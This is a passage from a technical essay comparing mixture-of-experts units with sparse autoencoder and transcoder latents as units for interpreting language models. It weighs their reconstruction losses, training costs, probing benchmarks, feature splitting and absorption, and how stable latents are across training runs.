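| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
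| OpenWebText | 22.83 | 31.60 | 18.36 | 19.42 | 17.19 | 15.43 | 14.78 |
| LAMBADA | 32.71 | 38.21 | 27.63 | 28.11 | 24.31 | 20.82 | 21.34 |
| WikiText-103 | 49.89 | 55.33 | 45.22 | 43.80 | 37.87 | 35.41 | 35.01 |
| WikiText-2 | 44.36 | 49.16 | 38.90 | 42.58 | 35.70 | 34.71 | 35.16 |

On OpenWebText, the SAE raises perplexity by 38%, which is a rise in loss of about 0.33 nats. This is slightly larger than the drop in loss of about 0.28 nats from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium, which has nearly three times the parameters. Perplexity rises less on the other collections, by 17% on LAMBADA and 11% on each WikiText set, so looking only at OpenWebText would exaggerate the SAE's effect. The only SAE site that Yang and colleagues name for these models is the residual stream after layer 8, so the figures probably reflect a single substitution.

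Their chess models look much better by another measure, with the SAE preserving about 96% of performance. Yang and colleagues contrast this with 100% for MoE-X, but that figure is true by definition because analysing MoE-X's own neurons involves no substitution. The 96% may also sound better than it is, because scores of this kind usually compare the loss with the SAE to the loss after deleting the activations. If deletion would raise a model's loss from 3 nats to 10, an SAE that recovers 96% of the gap leaves the loss at 3.28. That increase is about as large as the difference in loss between GPT-2 small and medium.

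Park and colleagues tested a stronger model, Gemma 2 2B, on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, using dictionaries of about 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs. The model's average accuracy was 0.571 without SAEs. It fell to 0.473 with SAEs on the feed-forward outputs and to 0.337 with SAEs on the residual stream.

Random guessing would average about 0.317 on these benchmarks, which offer between two and five answers per question. The model with feed-forward SAEs keeps about 61% of the original model's margin over guessing, and the model with residual-stream SAEs keeps about 8%. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, the residual-stream SAEs lower accuracy from 0.709 to 0.259, and guessing would score 0.25.

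The two sites differ so much partly because an SAE on a feed-forward output distorts only what that layer adds to the residual stream, while an SAE on the residual stream has to reconstruct everything the earlier layers have written. Any information it drops is lost to all later layers.

The number of layers replaced at once also matters. If one SAE preserved 97% of some signal and the losses multiplied, then 26 of them, one for each layer of Gemma 2 2B, would preserve only 45%. The loss may be larger in practice, because each SAE after the first receives distorted activations that it never saw in training. The near-total collapse on the residual stream suggests that many layers were replaced at once, since GPT-2 small still worked reasonably well with probably only one layer replaced. We therefore can't use the averages to judge how faithful a single SAE is. They are more relevant to explaining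 a whole model through latents. In a separate test with a dictionary of 262,000 latents, inserting the SAE lowered accuracy on the MMLU exam questions by only about 4 percentage points.

The substitution tests measure how much of the model's computation the latents explain. Any drop in performance they reveal is a practical problem only if someone wants to run the model on the latents themselves. A researcher can instead read latents off the original activations, or keep the error term, and neither changes the model's output.

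### Fitted experts and transcoders

Ordinary experts add up exactly to the layer's computation because they are part of the original model, not because they are small networks rather than single directions. The Mixture of Decoders, which Oldfield and colleagues fit to a dense layer after training, is also made of experts, but it only approximates the layer and so has a reconstruction error.

The form of an imitation still affects the size of its error. Oldfield and colleagues compared their Mixture of Decoders layer with transcoders in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Llama 3.2 3B. They trained every imitation on 480 million tokens and gave the two types almost the same number of parameters. They then replaced the real feed-forward layer with each imitation and measured the model's loss at different values of K, the number of experts or latents active for each token. With the Mixture of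 Decoders, the loss was lower at every K and hardly depended on K. At the smallest values of K, its squared error was up to ten times smaller than the transcoders'. It also did better than skip transcoders, which add a direct linear map from the layer's input to its output.

Another test had Pythia-410M continue the opening words of 512 web documents, with and without an imitation layer, and compared the resulting texts. This is a hard test, because one changed word can alter everything that follows. In the eight printed examples, the Mixture of Decoders reproduced the original model's displayed continuation seven times, the transcoder three times and an SAE never. Eight examples are very few, but the full set of 512 also favoured the Mixture of Decoders.

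But I would be careful about reading this as a win for experts, because K counts different things in the two designs. In GPT-2 small with K = 32, a transcoder computes its output from 32 latent values. The Mixture of Decoders uses 32 expert weights and also z, a dense list of 3,072 neuron values that every active expert transforms. A researcher who had labelled all 32 active experts would still need to explain the values in z.

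In an extreme case, z could reproduce the original layer's neuron activations. Suppose one expert runs on every token with a weight of 1, and every entry of its vector c is 1. Its matrix, diag(c)D, is then D, and the layer computes ŷ = Dz. Since z is as long as the original layer's list of neurons and can use the same activation function, training could copy the original weights into the encoder and D. The error would be zero with K = 1, but the "decomposition" would be the original dense layer and no easier to understand.

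Trained layers move part of the way in this direction. Oldfield and colleagues found that one shared expert tends to learn a common base transformation, while the other experts handle what is particular to each token. Layers trained without a shared expert lost only a little accuracy, so the shared expert isn't the whole explanation. Their results for lower-rank experts are more telling. These experts reconstructed the layer less well than full-rank experts, but still far better than transcoders. They also act on a dense z, so I think z accounts for a good part of the advantage.

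A low reconstruction error is useful, but it has to be weighed against how much of the model's computation the units leave undescribed. In a transcoder, the undescribed part goes into the reconstruction error, whereas in a Mixture of Decoders it can remain inside the units.

### What native units cost in training

An ordinary mixture of experts involves no trade-off for interpretability, because developers choose it for its performance. The trade-off arises when someone changes the architecture to make the units more readable, and it then affects every user of the model, whether or not anyone studies the units.

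Monet has the most direct comparison with dense models. Park and colleagues trained Monet and LLaMA-style models at three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens. Their average accuracies on the eight benchmarks, without examples in the prompt and then with five examples, were:

| Size of LLaMA / Monet | LLaMA | Monet, vertical | Monet, horizontal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 770M / 850M | 0.463; 0.492 | 0.453; 0.485 | 0.446; 0.466 |
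| 1.3B / 1.4B | 0.484; 0.518 | 0.478; 0.510 | 0.463; 0.487 |
| 3.8B / 4.1B | 0.520; 0.567 | 0.511; 0.550 | 0.503; 0.535 |

LLaMA scores higher than Monet in every comparison, although Monet has slightly more parameters. Monet's vertical version scores 0.006 to 0.017 lower than LLaMA, and its horizontal version scores 0.017 to 0.032 lower. The gap does not close as the models grow. With five examples, the vertical version's gap is widest at the largest size.

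Monet also lacks the usual saving in computation. Skipping different halves of experts for different tokens is awkward on current hardware, so the layer computes all 512 halves of each kind and multiplies the unselected ones by zero. At the middle size, a forward pass takes about 8% more computation than in the dense model. It would take 29% more if each layer had its own router, but Park and colleagues reuse each routing decision for four consecutive layers. This reduces accuracy only from 0.511 to 0.510.

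These losses are modest next to the 0.098 that Gemma 2 2B lost with feed-forward SAEs, but Monet's gap is the permanent loss from building the model differently, whereas Gemma's measures what its latents fail to capture. The Monet comparison also stops early in training. OLMoE, a standard mixture of experts, rose from 0.502 after 100 billion tokens to 0.571 after 5,000 billion, so Monet's gap might have narrowed or widened with more training.

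MoE-X has slightly worse perplexity than Switch, though not consistently. In the table above, the small MoE-X is worse on three of the four collections, and the medium one is worse on two and better on two. Both beat the GPT-2 models of the same nominal size, but the comparison is unequal because the mixtures use more parameters per token. The small mixtures use about 180 million against GPT-2 small's 124 million, and the medium ones use 555 million against 354 million.

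Yang and colleagues matched the models' active parameters in their chess experiments, and the losses hardly differed. MoE-X reached 0.211, Switch 0.212 and the dense model 0.213, while PEER and the two versions of Monet fell between 0.210 and 0.214. However, they started MoE-X from the weights of a trained dense model, because each expert sees only a fraction of the tokens and learns slowly from scratch. A comparison of training compute should include that earlier training.

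Mankash and colleagues show most clearly what is lost when a layer with readable outputs replaces an ordinary mixture of experts. In their layer, MoWE, each expert writes to a single output coordinate. They trained two 19-layer models of each kind on 10 billion tokens of scientific text and source code.

| Model | Total parameters | Multiply-add operations per token | Evaluation loss, nats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
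| Dense | 103.5M | 133.2M | 2.452 |
| MoWE | 274.2M | 133.4M | 2.417 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 363.7M | 137.8M | 2.22 |

MoWE does slightly better than the dense model for the same computation, though it stores more than twice as many weights. The difference of 0.035 nats is about ten times the difference between two runs of the same design. MoWE's advantage also depends on long training. The dense model did better until about 5.5 billion tokens, and in a 10-layer pilot it was still 0.07 nats better at the end.

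MoWE's loss is about 0.2 nats higher than the standard mixture of experts', which means its perplexity is 22% higher. This is a large drop in performance for a developer who was going to use a mixture of experts anyway. Some of the gap may come from size, since the standard model has a third more parameters. The restriction causes that size difference, because a standard expert needs weights for all 768 output coordinates and a MoWE expert needs them for only one.

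MoWE also required extra engineering. Mankash and colleagues ran 25 smaller experiments to find router settings that trained well. With one setting, the router used the equivalent of only 28 of 512 experts. The team wrote special code to speed up the layer, and with it MoWE processes text at 97.7% of the dense model's speed.

### What dictionaries cost to fit

The computation needed to train SAEs depends mostly on how much of the model they cover. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. An SAE with 65,536 latents for Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 entries, has about 302 million parameters, and those that Park and colleagues used were trained on 8 billion tokens. The model has about 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. By this estimate, training one SAE takes about 0.05% of the model's training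 computation, and training one for each of the 26 layers takes a little over 1%. Recording the activations adds about 0.1% if all the SAEs share one pass through the text.

Training one dictionary per layer takes little computation, but researchers usually want dictionaries for several sites in each layer, in several sizes and at several levels of sparsity, because nobody knows the right settings beforehand. Gemma Scope covers every layer of two models and some layers of a third. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) report that it took more than 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3, and that they stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. Google DeepMind's successor, Gemma Scope 2 (2025), needed about 110 petabytes of storage and has more than a trillion parameters in total.

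Even a single set of transcoders can take a lot of storage. Those that Oldfield and colleagues trained for Llama 3.2 3B have 604 million parameters each. One for each of the model's 28 layers would come to about 17 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the model itself has.

The main difference is therefore whether the burden falls on researchers or on the model's users. A research group can fit dictionaries once and share them without affecting users. A redesigned architecture supplies its units without any fitting, but it has extra computation or higher loss every time the model runs. Using the experts in an existing standard mixture of experts requires no fitting and adds no computation or loss, so it makes sense to find out what they can explain before fitting a dictionary to every layer.

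## Measuring which concepts have a unit of their own

A set of units can cover a model by including every part of the network or by including a unit for each concept the network represents. A complete list of a layer's neurons covers the whole layer but may not include a neuron for French text. A dictionary fitted to one layer may include a latent for French text while leaving out the other layers.

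### The parts of a model that experts do not reach

Experts exist only in feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, so an expert cannot move information between tokens. To predict "Mary" after "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", the model has to carry the name from the start of the sentence to the last token, and only attention can do that. An expert at the last token can respond to the name once it arrives. A researcher who examined only experts would miss the step that moved "Mary" rather than "John".

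Some information also passes through the residual stream without any expert processing it. If attention in layer 5 writes that the subject is plural, and attention in layer 20 uses this, the concept may never appear in an expert's output. An SAE fitted to the residual stream between those layers could have a latent for it. However, a latent that is active at one token doesn't show which earlier token the information came from, so the researcher also needs the attention weights to trace the source.

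This wider reach makes the comparisons below harder to interpret. Most of the SAE tests use activations from the residual stream, while most of the expert tests use neurons inside feed-forward layers. A latent can therefore score well on a concept that came from attention.

### Chess positions as a list of concepts

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a language model, but a chess position gives a partial one for a model trained on chess games. Yang and colleagues trained eight-layer models on the written records of 16 million games, one character at a time. The records list moves, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and never show the board, so a model has to track the pieces to predict moves well. The 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece give 768 yes-or-no properties, such as "white knight on f3".

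The test treats each unit as a detector for each property. The detector answers yes when the unit's activation exceeds some fraction of its maximum. Its precision is the share of its yes answers that are right, and its recall is the share of true cases that it finds. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For each property, the researchers keep the best F1 that any single unit reaches at any threshold. Coverage is the average of these best scores over all 768 properties.

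Reconstruction measures how well the units together recover the whole board. For each property, the researchers use training games to find every unit that detects it with a precision of at least 0.95. On new games, they predict that a piece is on a square if any of the units found for that property is active, and compute the F1 score of the predicted board.

Coverage and reconstruction scores can differ widely. Suppose five units each respond to a different fifth of the positions with a white knight on f3, and to no other positions. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, so the best F1 is only 0.33. Together they find every such position, so reconstruction for this property is perfect. High reconstruction with low coverage therefore suggests that the model divides a property among several precise units.

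These are the scores for layer 6, with the number of active parameters held equal:

| Feed-forward layer | Coverage | Reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dense, GELU (GPT-2 style) | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Dense, GEGLU | 0.255 | 0.394 |
| Dense, SoLU | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet, horizontal | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, vertical | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| PEER | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Switch | 0.424 | 0.734 |
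| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |

A board holds at most 32 pieces, so no more than 32 of the 768 properties are true at once. A unit that was active on every board would average an F1 of at most 0.08. All the models do much better, but a unit that responded only to opening moves would also beat 0.08, because most pieces are still on their home squares then. The table has no row for random units, so it doesn't show how much of the coverage comes from such shortcuts.

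MoE-X and Switch, the standard mixture of experts, have the best scores. The units here are neurons scaled by their expert's routing weight, so the results do not show that whole experts correspond to board properties. Switch and MoE-X also have four times as many units as the dense model, with 16,384 neurons in the layer (eight experts of 2,048) compared with 4,096. Picking the best unit from a larger set would tend to raise coverage even if the typical neuron matched board properties no better.

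MoE-X's advantage over Switch is almost entirely in reconstruction. When Yang and colleagues changed only the experts' activation function, from GELU to ReLU, reconstruction rose from 0.734 to 0.829 and coverage fell from 0.424 to 0.418. ReLU seems to produce more units that are rarely wrong, but not better single detectors. In the dense model, switching to ReLU lowered both scores.

MoE-X's reconstruction score depends heavily on starting from a trained dense model. When trained from scratch, MoE-X had slightly better coverage than a dense model that continued training (0.398 versus 0.377) but slightly worse reconstruction (0.657 versus 0.674).

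Monet and PEER both scored below the ordinary dense model on coverage and reconstruction. This is surprising because Park and colleagues designed Monet to have monosemantic experts, and PEER's one-neuron experts look well suited to representing one concept each. In both designs, experts share parts of their routing scores, and Yang and colleagues suspect that this sharing caused the poor results.

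They did not test this hypothesis, for instance by giving the same experts an ordinary router. Unequal training is another possible explanation. Switch's scores are identical to those of MoE-X with both of its changes removed, so Switch probably also started from the weights of a trained dense model. Monet and PEER probably did not, because their experts have a different shape from a dense layer. The starting weights can't be the whole explanation, since MoE-X trained from scratch still had higher coverage than Monet or PEER. But PEER spreads its training over far more experts than MoE-X does, and each expert may have been trained on too few games.

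The chess experiments also include a preliminary study of an SAE, with a different set-up. A dense model with 8,192 neurons per layer reached a coverage of 0.53. An SAE with 4,096 latents, applied to a smaller dense model with 2,048 neurons per layer, reached 0.45. The larger model had twice as many units as the SAE, and its units were feed-forward neurons, whereas the SAE read the residual stream.

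Yang and colleagues describe the total parameters as similar. By a rough count, the wide model has 75 million and the smaller one 25 million, and one SAE of this size adds only about 4 million, so the totals are close only if every layer has its own SAE. The result is good evidence that widening a model can give more concepts their own neuron, but weak evidence against SAEs, because the dictionary didn't have the same number of units as the wide model.

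Both scores are higher than MoE-X's 0.428, and neither comes from a mixture of experts. Differences in training may explain some of the gap, and Yang and colleagues report that MoE-X beats the SAE at equal total parameters in a separate comparison across sizes. Still, the chess results overall are clearer evidence for wide layers than for experts over latents.

### Looking for a concept in a single neuron

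For ordinary text, researchers usually measure coverage with k-sparse probing. They choose a concept, such as "this token is inside a LaTeX fraction", and collect tokens with and without it. For each neuron j, they compute how much its average activation differs between the two groups:

aⱼ = |mean(hⱼ with the concept) − mean(hⱼ without it)|

A sparse probe is a simple linear classifier trained on only the k neurons whose activations differ most between tokens with and without the concept, then tested on new tokens. If the probe scores as well with k = 1 as with k = 64, one neuron is enough to detect the concept. If the score climbs steadily with k, the concept is spread over many neurons in the layer.

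A good score at k = 1 shows that a single neuron tracks a concept, but not that it responds only to that concept. A neuron that responded to both LaTeX fractions and Korean text would pass the fraction test if the comparison tokens included little Korean.

Balanced samples also make detectors of rare concepts look more accurate than they are. Suppose a neuron responds to 95% of tokens with the concept and 5% of those without it. Its F1 is 0.95 on a sample where half the tokens have the concept. If the concept occurs in one token per thousand, as it might in ordinary text, only about 2% of the tokens the neuron responds to have the concept.

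Herbst and colleagues used this method to compare six mixtures of experts with six dense models. Their 58 concepts were 16 parts of speech, 12 LaTeX structures, 20 code structures and 10 properties of the text itself, such as whether a token contains a digit. They tested k at powers of two from 1 to 64. Neurons inside experts scored better than neurons in dense models in almost every comparison. The gap was largest at k = 1, where the best expert often did nearly as well with one neuron as with many. OLMoE, which uses about one billion parameters per token, beat the dense OLMo-7B. Models that activate a smaller fraction of their experts also scored better. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates 8 of 128, did better than Mixtral, which activates 2 of 8.

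These results fit the prediction that sparse routing reduces superposition, but three features of the design make the gap hard to interpret.

For each expert, Herbst and colleagues kept only the tokens the router had sent to it. They reasoned that this shows what the expert itself represents, since the router has already made a coarse selection. But concept tokens that went to other experts then don't lower a neuron's score. If an expert receives 100 of 2,500 concept tokens and one of its neurons detects all 100 without error, the neuron's F1 is 1. Over the full sample, its recall would be 4% and its F1 about 0.08.

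The filter can also unbalance the sample. The team balanced the tokens before filtering and describes no rebalancing afterwards. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert have the concept, a probe that always predicts the concept has an F1 of 0.95 without using any neuron, compared with 0.67 on a balanced sample. Such an expert would, as a whole, be a good detector of the concept, which supports experts as units, but its neurons could still be polysemantic.

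The mixtures also have many more candidates for the best score. For each concept and each k, the researchers report the score of the best layer in a dense model, or of the best expert in any layer of a mixture. Qwen3-4B has 36 candidates and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144. The mixture's candidates also have smaller test sets. Each concept has 5,000 tokens, and a quarter of those that reach a layer or expert are used for testing. A dense layer receives all 5,000 and is tested on 1,250, while an average Qwen3-30B-A3B expert receives about 312 and is tested on about 78.

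If every candidate had a true accuracy of 0.80 and the errors were independent, the best of the 36 dense layers would score about 0.82 by luck alone, and the best of the 6,144 experts about 0.95. This is an extreme case, because real experts do not all have the same accuracy. But sparser routing usually means more candidates and fewer test tokens for each, so luck could also contribute to the trend across mixtures. A useful control would divide each dense layer into random groups of neurons the size of an expert and test each group on a random subset of tokens. If the gap remained, that would be much stronger evidence that routing makes neurons cleaner.

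Finally, the probes read neurons, whereas Herbst and colleagues go on to recommend whole experts as the unit of analysis. They argue that an expert's neurons serve related purposes because the router sends it related tokens. This is plausible, but the probes do not test it.

The comparison supports the claim that neurons in experts are better units than neurons in dense layers. It has no SAE or transcoder baseline, so it does not show how either kind of neuron compares with latents.

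### The same test on SAE latents

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) applied k-sparse probing to more than 200 SAEs. Their 35 tasks are to classify whole texts: the profession in a short biography, the topic of a news story, the language of a speech, the programming language of a file, and the product category or sentiment of a review. They average each latent over the text before probing. In Gemma 2 2B, all the SAEs clearly beat probes on individual entries of the residual stream, which scored 0.65. That baseline is easy to beat, and neurons would be a harder one.

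*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) gives more precise figures from tests of a published dictionary of about 65,000 latents for the same model. On the default SAEBench tasks, accuracy was 0.722 with one latent and 0.852 with five. On a larger collection of 113 datasets, the scores were 0.763 and 0.800 respectively. One of the newer SAEs in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reached 0.765 and 0.810 on the same 113 datasets. Random guessing on balanced data would score 0.5, so one latent often carries information about a concept without isolating it.

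These figures are not directly comparable with the near-perfect scores that expert neurons sometimes reach. The SAE scores come from one dictionary at one layer, with no search over the rest of the model. Many of the SAE tasks are also harder. They include judging whether a headline ran on a front page and whether one sentence follows from another, while several of the expert concepts are as simple as a capital letter at the start of a token.

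Chanin also tested whether probing measures what it should by training 35 SAEs, each with 4,096 latents, on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions. SAEs that scored better on single-latent probing usually matched the true directions better, with a rank correlation of 0.70. For rare directions that the SAEs had no room for, the correlation was 0.01, as it should be. When probes used 16 latents, almost every SAE scored above 0.99, although their average match to the true directions ranged only from 0.56 to 0.79. A nearly perfect score on a multi-latent probe therefore does not show that the individual latents match the true directions.

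More seriously, Chanin reports that a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues found that baselines with random features matched trained SAEs on sparse probing. A large dictionary has so many directions that some may separate the two groups well enough by chance. The same concern applies to searching through thousands of experts.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled the 113 datasets for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and tested whether SAE latents help to detect concepts better than ordinary methods that read the whole activation vector. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured it on test data, first choosing only among the ordinary methods and then with SAE probes added. In Gemma 2 9B, an SAE probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes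 brought no average gain when training examples were few or the classes unbalanced, and they did worse than ordinary logistic regression when labels were noisy or the test texts differed from the training texts.

The latents are therefore a poor choice for anyone who wants the best detector. The result matters less for choosing units, because an ordinary probe combines every entry of the vector and does not divide the model into parts. It does show that the model holds information about some concepts that the selected latents fail to capture, even when a probe on the latents can use 128 of them. Expert neurons have not yet been compared with an equally strong baseline.

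### Experts and latents on the same layer

Oldfield and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They fit the experts in their Mixture of Decoders to an already trained dense layer, then probed them alongside transcoders and SAEs for the same layer. The numbers of units were similar, with 21,490 experts and 24,576 transcoder latents in GPT-2 small. For each task, they took the 100 units with the largest difference in average activation, trained a probe on each one, and reported the best F1 score.

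On 24 tasks from SAEBench, single experts did about as well as single transcoder latents, and both beat SAE latents on news topics. Experts did slightly worse on average on 10 harder tasks, where a probe had to infer a person's occupation or gender, or whether the person was alive, from the activations at the surname.

The tie is less informative than it looks because the probes compared only input directions. They used each expert's routing score and each transcoder latent's activation, both taken before the selection step, and both are dot products of the layer's input with one direction. The test therefore ignores the matrix that each expert applies afterwards, which is the main difference between the designs. The SAE took the layer's output as its input, which may explain some of its lower scores. These experts are also post-hoc units, so the result can't show whether experts trained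 with a model cover more concepts than latents do.

A fairer test would compare whole experts, the neurons inside them, and the latents of a transcoder at the same layer of one mixture-of-experts model. It would use every token, including those the router doesn't send to the expert being tested, and choose the best unit on one set of tokens before scoring it on another. It would also repeat the search with an equal number of random units, to show how much of each score comes from the number of units searched.

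### Concepts that nobody put on the list

Even that test would cover only the concepts the evaluator thought of. With one latent per concept, 113 datasets involve at most 113 of a dictionary's 65,000 latents, less than 0.2%. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that tests of this kind examine only a fraction of each SAE. The scores would be the same whether the other latents represented useful concepts that nobody has named or nothing coherent.

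The choice of concepts to test can also favour one kind of unit. Herbst and colleagues found most of their concepts by matching character patterns, which suits neurons that respond to local syntax. A list of legal doctrines or emotional tones might rank the models differently. In chess, a unit that responded whenever the king was in danger would get little credit, although the danger might matter more for the next move than the location of any single piece.

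Low scores are ambiguous too. The model may not represent the concept at all, which Karvonen and colleagues suspect is why several of their measures behave differently in the much smaller Pythia-160M. It may also represent the concept at another level of detail. If a dictionary has separate latents for nurses, surgeons and dentists, no single one will detect "medical profession" well, but a few together will. The score rises from 0.722 with one latent to 0.852 with five, which suggests that this happens often, although five latents would also score higher than one if each were a noisy detector of the same concept.

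## Judging how fine the units should be

How finely a set of units divides a model's concepts depends largely on how many units there are. Developers have already set the number of experts. Among the models that *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) lists, it ranges from 16 per layer in Phi-3.5-MoE to 256 in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Getting 1,000 experts in a layer of either would mean training another model. SAEs of different sizes, by contrast, can be fitted to the same model. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compares eight SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 latents, all fitted to the same site in GPT-2 small.

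How often an average unit is active gives a rough measure of how fine the units are. OLMoE runs 8 of its 64 experts on each token, so an average expert is active on one token in eight. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, it is active on one in sixteen. In a sparse autoencoder with 64 of 16,384 latents active, an average latent is active on one token in 256. An expert therefore processes much more varied material, though it may add very little on many of its tokens. Park and colleagues give this as a reason for Monet's very large number of experts, arguing that when there are only a few, each covers unrelated concepts.

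### How a larger dictionary splits a concept

Suppose a model represents each punctuation mark as the sum of a shared direction p and a direction specific to that mark: c for commas, f for full stops and q for question marks. All four directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The activation on a comma is then p + c.

An SAE with room for only one of these latents might use p, which would be active on all punctuation and leave c, f or q in the reconstruction error. An SAE with room for four could learn p, c, f and q. On a comma, p and c would each be active with a value of 1, and the reconstruction would be exact.

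Three latents with the directions p + c, p + f and p + q, rescaled to length 1, also reconstruct everything exactly. Only one is active on a comma, with a value of √2, or about 1.41, so the sparsity penalty falls from 2λ to about 1.41λ. This also leaves one latent free for something else. In this solution, which is an example of feature splitting, the dictionary has a latent for each mark and none for punctuation, even though p is still part of all three directions.

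Splitting a general concept into narrower latents is often harmless. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for an uppercase "L", and either version could be useful. Splitting matters more if the model uses the general concept. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes this point about punctuation, where the missing general category may be the one that affects the model's behaviour.

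### Latents with holes in them

Feature absorption is a partial split and is harder to notice. The general latent remains but is inactive in cases that a narrower latent covers. Chanin and colleagues found an example in a published SAE with about 16,000 latents for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One latent looked like a detector for tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on most such tokens but not on "short", which had its own latent.

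The model still represented the fact that the word starts with S. The "short" latent's direction contained a small "starts with S" component, about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. When the researchers asked the model for the word's first letter, ablating the "short" latent had a far larger effect than ablating any other latent. After they removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, ablating the latent had no significant effect.

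The arithmetic is the same as for punctuation. Representing "short" with one latent for the letter and another for the word incurs a sparsity penalty of 2λ, while a single latent that combines the two directions incurs 1.41λ. Many rarer S-words have no latent of their own, so they still need the general latent, which ends up representing "starts with S, except for 'short'".

To check that this comes from the SAE's training objective, Chanin and colleagues built artificial activations from four known, perpendicular directions. When the four were active independently, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly. They then made direction 1 (active 5% of the time) appear only together with direction 0 (active 25% of the time). The latent for direction 0 was then inactive whenever direction 1 was present, so it missed a fifth of direction 0's occurrences. The example had no noise or superposition,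 and the SAE had exactly one latent per direction.

In language models, absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones, and was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. The measure probably understates how often absorption happens, since it counts a case only when the main latents are completely inactive and a single other latent has a dominant effect. All of these measurements concern first letters, a concept chosen because the right answers are easy to check, so the rate for concepts such as deception could be quite different.

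Sparsity can also merge concepts that aren't hierarchically related. Leask and colleagues give the example of three colours and three shapes, which a small SAE could represent with six latents. A larger SAE could use nine, one for each combination. This is sparser, because a blue square activates one latent instead of two, but the SAE no longer has a latent for blue.

### Different dictionaries for the same model

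Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs with large enough dictionaries find canonical units, meaning units that form a unique, complete set and cannot be divided further.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether smaller SAEs are complete by adding latents from larger ones, a method it calls stitching. If adding a latent improves the small SAE's reconstruction, the latent holds information that the small SAE lacked. If reconstruction gets worse, the small SAE already had an equivalent and now represents the same information twice, so the equivalents are swapped instead. When the larger SAE had 1,536 latents and the smaller had 768, 657 of the larger SAE's latents had no close match in the smaller one. One of them responds to "make sure". The smaller SAE's squared error is 3.29 on inputs where this latent is active and 2.70 elsewhere, while the larger SAE's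 is 2.52 and 2.23. New latents kept appearing at each doubling up to 12,288, so the smaller SAEs had been missing information as well as describing it coarsely.

A "meta-SAE" was trained on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents to see whether those latents could be divided. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four to reconstruct each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

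The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts it lists for each latent leave out a good deal. A direction that can be broken into parts may still be a sensible unit if the model uses it whole. The "capital E" component does suggest absorption, however, because absorption would put this kind of component into a latent for a name. Leask and colleagues advise trying several dictionary sizes and picking one to suit the task.

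Even SAEs of the same size can learn different latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) fitted two SAEs with 32,768 latents to one feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M. They trained both on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then paired the latents to be as similar as possible, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42% were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

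Adding SAEs trained from different random seeds reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one still had no match in the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents had clear descriptions, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A researcher who trains only one SAE will therefore miss some concepts that training another would have revealed.

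The orphans may matter less than one would expect from their number. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 top-k SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of runs. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, but the dictionaries were half the size, the model and site were different, and only the decoder directions had to match. About half of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and a tenth in at most 5%. Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents were also more likely to respond to fragments of words.

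Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable latents are different ways of dividing up the same region. If twenty concepts lie in a plane, two axes can describe it, and many choices of axes work about equally well, so each run may produce a different set. In an artificial test with 80 ordinary directions and 20 confined to a plane, SAEs recovered the 80 nearly every time. The latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs found the same plane. In GPT-2, too, the unstable latents from different runs occupied much the same subspace.

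The type of SAE makes a large difference. With 16,384 latents and similar sparsity, Gerasimov and colleagues found:

| SAE type | Latents active per token | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| Hierarchical top-k (one SAE trained for several values of k) | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
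| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

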